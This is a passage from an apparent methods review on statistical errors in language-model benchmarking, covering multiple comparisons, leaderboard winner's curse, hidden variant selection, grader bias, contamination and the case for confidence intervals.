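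Liu and colleagues had only three runs for each of their models, but the improvements were very large compared with the variation between runs. The t statistics ranged from 12.6 to 15.6, well above the correct cutoff of 4.3, and all three p-values were 0.012 after Holm's correction. The remaining weakness is the assumption of normality, which three runs are too few to check.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* runs paired t tests with users as the units, after averaging the three seeds to avoid counting each user three times. Because the units are users, the significant results apply only to the trained systems, not to the training methods behind them.

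### Choosing which comparisons to report

Reviews of older fields suggest that researchers often leave multiple comparisons uncorrected. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* found that 19 of the 52 studies that used significance tests ran only uncorrected pairwise tests, even though they compared their own method with a median of six competitors. The defect prediction audit found that 18 of 46 studies made no correction. The median number of tests was 24, and one study ran 704. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 71%.

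Choosing among runs or settings has a similar effect but leaves no visible list of tests. If a team reports the best of three runs while a competitor reports an average, the team's score will be, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above its model's mean, assuming scores are normally distributed. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on SWE-bench Verified had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so reporting the best run would by itself create an average lead of 1.3 points. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* notes that a significance test does not remove the bias if it uses the same data the researchers used to choose their settings.

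Leaderboards select a winner even when every entry is an honest single result. The model at the top is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its ability. Xu and colleagues call this the winner's curse and estimate its size by resampling:

1. Draw a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, smaller than the full set, and rank all models on it.
2. Calculate how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same model's score on all tasks.
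3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), where here m is the number of tasks in each sample and N the number in the benchmark, because luck matters less in the full set.

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven. On SWE-bench Verified, two models tied for first at 79.2%, which the method lowers to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is half the standard error of a single score on 500 tasks.

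Many new records beat the old one by less than this. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were below 0.9. This comparison is rough, because the previous record was usually a lucky score too, so part of the overstatement cancels when one record is subtracted from the other. Even so, the order of the top models is very uncertain. When Xu and colleagues resampled the tasks, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed model 26.4%.

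Xu and colleagues also checked the correction on real data by ranking the models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 points after it. The overstatement shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

### Variants that nobody else sees

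A developer can also test many versions of a model privately and submit only the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a documented case in which Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before a release. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested or how similar they were, so they cannot apply an ordinary correction for multiple comparisons.

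Similarity matters because near-identical variants get nearly the same score, and choosing the best of them gains little. In Yang and Chen's calculations, 27 variants require the same cutoff as 5 to 19 independent attempts. The same model gives the false positive rate when nobody corrects for the selection. The table assumes a one-sided 5% test, 27 variants that are all exactly as good as the competitor, and a correlation of 0.5 between each variant's score and the competitor's:

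| Correlation between the variants' scores | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 43% |
| 0.56 | 35% |
| 0.71 | 26% |

The correlation has to be calculated for the score the leaderboard uses. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions). The variants' answers had a correlation of about 0.90 across all questions. But the combined score weights the two tests equally, and GSM8K contributes 91% of its random variation. The correlation between the variants' combined scores was only 0.46. An auditor who used 0.90 would conclude that hidden selection hardly matters.

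Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer significant, rather than guessing the actual number. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors. If the hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, that lead would remain significant with up to 17 of them, but not with 27. On the second version, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant under all their adjustments for 27 variants.

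Most leads on the leaderboard were too small for hidden selection to matter. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model beats the next-ranked model from another provider. Only three passed even an uncorrected test, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Moving up one place is therefore almost never evidence of a better model. These results don't show that the whole ranking is noise, because neighbours in a ranking of nearly 400 models are bound to have similar scores.

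### Errors that more data cannot fix

All the problems so far come from chance, and a large enough benchmark makes the resulting errors small. But a bias in one model's favour stays the same size however many tasks there are, so adding tasks shrinks the standard error around the wrong value and makes the false difference look more significant.

**Biased graders.** Language models that grade answers can favour one system's style, and Arawjo found that tests on their uncorrected scores gave too many false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when common measures of agreement between the grader and human raters were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a more consistent grader adds less noise, so a small remaining bias is more likely to produce a significant result.

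Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference as the remedy. In the simplest version, the analyst takes the judge's average score over all items, then adds the average of the human score minus the judge's score on a randomly chosen subset. The human scores correct the judge's bias, and the judge's scores on the other items reduce the noise. In simulations with random subsets, the nine tests that Arawjo adapted this way had error rates close to 5%.

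**Models that change.** Companies can update a hosted model without changing its name. *HALLMARK* (2026), on tools that detect false citations, found a significant difference between two tools, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.035. Results from hosted models drifted by more than that lower limit between two rounds of data collection, so repeating the comparison a few weeks later might change the conclusion.

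**Unrepresentative tasks.** Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, only 17.1% chose any of their items at random from a defined set, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain. An exam written for people without calculators, for instance, contains mostly numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on it does not show how well a model calculates with harder ones.

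The mix of tasks can decide which method wins. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of helping language models to write secure code. One supplied general security knowledge and the other retrieved relevant checks from the project itself:

| Type of task | Tasks | General knowledge | Project's own checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 65 | 21.8% secure | 19.9% secure |
| Access control | 25 | 3.1% secure | 9.3% secure |
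| All tasks | 145 | 16.8% secure | 18.1% secure |

A benchmark that contained only memory-safety tasks would have put the first method ahead. The order of the methods also depended on how the researchers measured security. Rankings based on real attacks agreed only moderately with those based on automatic code analysis.

**Contamination.** If a model saw test items during training, its score partly measures memory. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes prior exposure more likely. Suppose two models would each pass 60% of new tasks, but one has memorised the answers to 10% of the benchmark. Its expected score rises to 64%. In a paired test, the memorising model would score significantly higher in about 45% of evaluations with 500 tasks and about 95% with 2,000.

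The measured effects of contamination range from negligible to very large. Yu and colleagues rewrote 40 of their tasks without changing what the code does, and the rate of secure solutions changed by at most 1.6 points. A model might still recognise a familiar vulnerability in rewritten code, so this check could miss some memorisation. Their main comparisons are less exposed to contamination than a leaderboard is, because they test different methods on the same language models, and what a model remembers helps every method.

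Zhao and colleagues measured a far larger effect for a specialised program that predicts training curves. On their scale, 0 means no better than assuming the curve stays flat, and 1 means a perfect forecast. The program scored 0.79 when its training data included closely related runs from the same experiment, and 0.28 when it did not. For their own trained models, removing 22 training records linked to the test runs changed the scores by at most 0.022.

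### How the sources of error compare

The table puts these problems on one scale. Each row gives the chance of reporting a difference between equally good models or methods with a nominal 5% test:

| Source of false positives | Example | False positive rate | Effect of adding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured covariance, uncorrected omnibus test | 4 models, 400 questions | 5.1% | Falls towards 5% |
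| Unstructured covariance, uncorrected omnibus test | 5 models, 12 tasks | 13.2% | Falls towards 5% |
| Normal cutoff with few seeds | 3 pairs of training runs | 18.9% | None, since it takes more runs |
| Uncorrected pairwise tests | 4 models, 400 questions | 19.2% | None |
| Best of 27 hidden variants | Correlation of 0.56 | 35% | None |
| Memorised answers to 10% of tasks | 500 tasks | 45% | Rises |
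| Memorised answers to 10% of tasks | 2,000 tasks | 95% | Rises |

The examples in the last three rows depend on assumptions about how many variants a developer tried or how much a model memorised, and the true values are rarely public. The Kenward-Roger correction addresses only the first three rows. For a leaderboard with hundreds of tasks, a reader should therefore spend little time on degrees of freedom and much more on how many comparisons the researchers made, who chose the winner, and where the tasks came from. For a training method with three seeds, the reader should check the cutoff first.

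### Estimates instead of verdicts

Some researchers would rather move away from significance testing altogether. Arawjo's software puts confidence intervals and effect sizes first and lets users switch off p-values, which many readers misinterpret. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) also favours intervals, because they show how large an effect may be and how uncertain it is.

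Yu and colleagues found that retrieving a project's own security checks raised the share of secure solutions by 5.5 points (p = 0.006), while supplying general security knowledge raised it by 4.2 points (p = 0.07). The estimates are only 1.3 points apart, but a reader who looks only at significance would conclude that the first method works and the second does not. Yu and colleagues calculated that their study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points, so it could easily miss a real improvement of 4 points. They had also decided before the analysis that improvements of at least 3 points matter in practice, and both estimates exceed that threshold.

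Confidence intervals summarize a comparison better than significance tests do, but they need the same care. With three pairs of runs, an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors misses the true difference as often as the corresponding test gives a false positive. An interval for the largest of 15 differences needs an adjustment for that selection. An interval from a contaminated benchmark can be narrow and still exclude the difference a buyer would see on new tasks.
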